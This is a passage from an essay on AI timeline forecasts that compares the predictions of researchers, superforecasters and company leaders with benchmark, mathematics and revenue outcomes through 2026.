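- *d*, how long it takes for the speed-up beyond normal, *u* − 1, to double

The wait is then

*d* · log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

In mid-2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up was 2 times, that the target was 20 times, and that the speed-up beyond normal was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so his estimates imply that the automated coder will arrive in the spring of 2028.

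The result is not very sensitive to how useful AI is today. If the present speed-up were only 1.2 times, the wait would be 33 months instead of 21. The doubling time matters more, because if it were twice as long, the wait would be too. Part of the evidence for it comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may exaggerate. A constant exaggeration would not alter the growth rate, but one that grew over time would make progress look faster than it is. The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible and that no government slows it.

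### Forecasts based on computing power

Older models put less weight on feedback and more on the cost of computation. The best known is biological anchors, which Ajeya Cotra developed in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. It first uses biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and growing to adulthood takes somewhat under 10⁹ seconds, so a low estimate is about 10²⁴ operations. A high estimate is roughly 10⁴¹, the number of operations that all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra spread her probabilities over several such estimates, most of them between these two.

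She then projected how much companies would spend on training, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the year a company could afford the required training run. The amount of computation required is hugely uncertain, but exponential growth reduces the effect of that uncertainty on the date. If the computation a company can effectively buy grows tenfold every two years, needing 1,000 times more delays the result by only six years.

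Formal models make assumptions easier to inspect, but forecasters who use them still disagree. Grace and colleagues list 2052 as the median date from Cotra's biological anchors model, close to their own survey's result. Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Other models in the same list produced dates from 2064, for one based on copying the human brain in software, to after 3000, for one that counts the scientific insights still needed.

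### The sceptics' arguments

LeCun doubts the first step, that scaling will be enough. Language models learn mostly from text by predicting the next word, and he argues that this does not give them the understanding of the physical world that children and animals pick up by watching and acting. He has also argued that their mistakes build up. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step, and mistakes are independent and permanent, its chance of getting through *n* steps without one is

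(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% after 100 steps and nearly zero after 1,000. The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are permanent. A model that checks its work can correct them, and the long hours that agents now work at Anthropic would be of little use if errors always built up this way. His point about the physical world is harder to answer. It matters more for HLMI than for Amodei's definition, which leaves out manual work.

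In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods, not dates, so the result does not necessarily contradict the company leaders' forecasts. Someone who agrees with the majority could still expect AGI by 2030 if they think the missing ideas will come soon. Hassabis himself has said that a few more breakthroughs may be necessary.

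Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through people and institutions, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that their view does not depend on evidence such as a disappointing new model.

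By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were expecting AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on its abilities. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. This is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than company leaders suggest, but it doesn't support a late date for HLMI, because that date depends on feasibility rather than adoption.

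Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, on which it has lagged. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Programming is relatively easy to check, so AI could become an excellent programmer, as the AI Futures Project expects, and still be poor at deciding what research is worth doing. The feedback loop would then be weaker than the company leaders hope, and human-level AI could arrive later. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

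## How both sides' forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI for 2028 or 2047. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Forecasters have also predicted smaller steps, such as AI winning a gold medal at a mathematics contest, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the accuracy of researchers, superforecasters and company leaders.

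### Predictions before the current boom

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They also found no evidence for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this result came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, they counted some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong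 and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and only 8% were more than 75 years away. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The data are very sparse, but even before most of today's AI companies existed, people trying to build AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This fits better with optimists choosing to work on AGI than with money making them optimistic.

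AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* explains that published predictions also make the field look more optimistic than it was, because optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, unlike the people who had publicly promised it sooner. The 20th-century record alone is therefore a reason to trust the surveys over the enthusiasts.

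### Researchers on particular tasks

The researchers' worst recent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and each carries a $1 million prize.

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, the company's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens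 of people had compiled the code and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. The proof came less than two years after researchers made their forecasts, and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

The forecast would be wrong even without the Riemann Hypothesis, which one could argue AI did not solve alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months. But in September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it had released 377 mathematical results, most of which its model produced from a single prompt.

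The LEAP panel's experts came closer. According to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. That question was easier because substantial help was enough. Even Todd, who expected fast progress, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

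The researchers' forecasts for other tasks were closer. In 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model through further training) by itself by 2028. By the end of 2025, AI had scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning. A score of 1 is the level of a human expert, though Epoch AI notes that the 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. AI probably reached the fine-tuning milestone a couple of years ahead of the forecast, a much smaller error than 28 years.

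Some of the 2016 forecasts seem to have been too early. Researchers surveyed that year gave AI an even chance of being able to do a truck driver's job by 2027, but those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates.

That count probably overstates how optimistic researchers were in 2016. The team kept every task on its list, including any that AI could already do. The curves it fits to people's answers start on the day of the survey, so a task that AI had mastered in 2021 would still get a date after 2023. This can't explain the later dates for truck drivers and surgeons, whose jobs AI clearly could not yet do. Researchers' forecasts were therefore too late for mathematics and probably too early for work that involves handling objects or dealing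 with people.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which they made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030.

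AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Superforecasters had predicted this would happen ten years later than it did, and experts five years later.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the same superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, and a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI had arrived. But they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 when the question described AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or change the economy as profoundly as that would. Superforecasters, like researchers, seem to give much later dates when asked about AI replacing workers.

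LEAP, which began in 2025, provides a more recent test. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd, a member of the panel, predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, and most panelists gave lower figures. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to solve nearly all the problems by the end of 2030.

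LEAP also asks about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

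AI had therefore passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left. These forecasts will almost certainly turn out too low. The experts' longer-term forecast looks even more cautious. They gave 2030 as the 50% date for a horizon of eight hours, while the superforecasters gave 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so if AI takes until the start of 2030 to get there, each doubling will have taken more than two and a half years, although the record had just doubled during the survey itself.

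Todd offers an explanation for errors like these, including his own. When scores grow at a steady percentage rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who see a score rise by two points and expect another two will quickly fall behind. He also says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

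### The company leaders' claims

Few of the leaders' forecasts of human-level AI have reached their target dates, with Musk's the main exception. In April 2024 he predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). The next month, when a Google employee asked how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year" (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*, 2025). Musk named no test for either claim, so the result could have been disputed. But by December 2025 he was giving 2026 as the earliest date, so he evidently did not think it had happened.

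Amodei's best-known short-term forecast is harder to judge. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. Zvi said at the time that he would bet against this, and later called it "definitively false" in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. He estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use.

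The dispute is over whose code Amodei meant. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reports that in September 2025 he said he had been talking about Anthropic, but objects that he did not say so in March. Most listeners took his March forecast to cover the whole industry, and on that reading he was wrong. If he meant only Anthropic, he may have been right, but the prediction was much less remarkable, because the company could direct its own engineers to use its own tools.

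Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. AI Forecast Ledger counts this forecast as a miss. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it four out of ten, saying the technology existed but the effect on output was "oversold". Altman's use of "may" also makes the forecast nearly impossible to get wrong. By August 2026 agents had visibly raised output at Anthropic, so he may have been about a year early, at least for companies that build AI.

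AI Forecast Ledger marks predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman as wrong. Of the five predictions it has settled, only the one about the olympiad gold medal came true. The site tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are probably more extreme than usual, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate the leaders are in general.

### Who has been closest

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers about 18 months of forecasts. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders mostly predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. He suggests that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

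He has a stake in this result because he published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and many concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced especially quickly. But he did not write LEAP's questions, and panelists answered them before anyone knew the results. He also reports his own wrong forecasts, in which he expected too little progress.

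His rule can be used to roughly correct the leaders' open forecasts. If promises take between one and three times as long as the leaders say, Hassabis's two to three years become two to nine, which puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. Even the latest date is more than a decade before the researchers' 2047. The rule comes from forecasts of a few months, though, and may not work over several years. Musk's forecast of May 2024 has already taken more than twice as long as he said.

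Epoch AI scored the forecasts for the end of 2025 from AI Digest's survey, and it gives reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from short-term accuracy.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
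| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact. Some participants had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores while the survey was open, including FrontierMath's, which rose from 2% to 24%. The participants also expected HLMI unusually early, but their accuracy doesn't by itself show that people who expect human-level AI soon understand AI progress better.

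But when Epoch AI split the participants by their HLMI dates, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. People with earlier HLMI dates tended to predict higher scores.

A person can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. He and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much benchmarks show about how far AI is from human level, so even perfect forecasts of next year's scores would not settle their disagreement.

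### From benchmarks to jobs

Benchmarks consist mostly of easily checked tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues see AI improving fastest. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI research, but Epoch AI says its problems are tidy, give fast feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. A real AI laboratory, by contrast, has millions of lines of code. Even the 80% success rate in METR's time horizon would be too low for many jobs, such as accounting, where it would mean getting one set of accounts in five wrong.

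In 2025, the skills that models learned on easily checked problems carried over to other tasks less than some people in the industry had hoped. Companies had trained "reasoning models" to work through problems step by step. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but they still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. People had expected broader gains because teaching earlier models to follow instructions had helped with almost everything users asked for.

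Revenue is evidence on the other side, since customers pay for what they find useful. AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

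So far AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected this, and it is one of the few questions on which the cautious view has been right. The lack of a large effect does not yet count against the company leaders' main forecasts, because they expect the largest effects to come from systems they say are still months or years away. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030.
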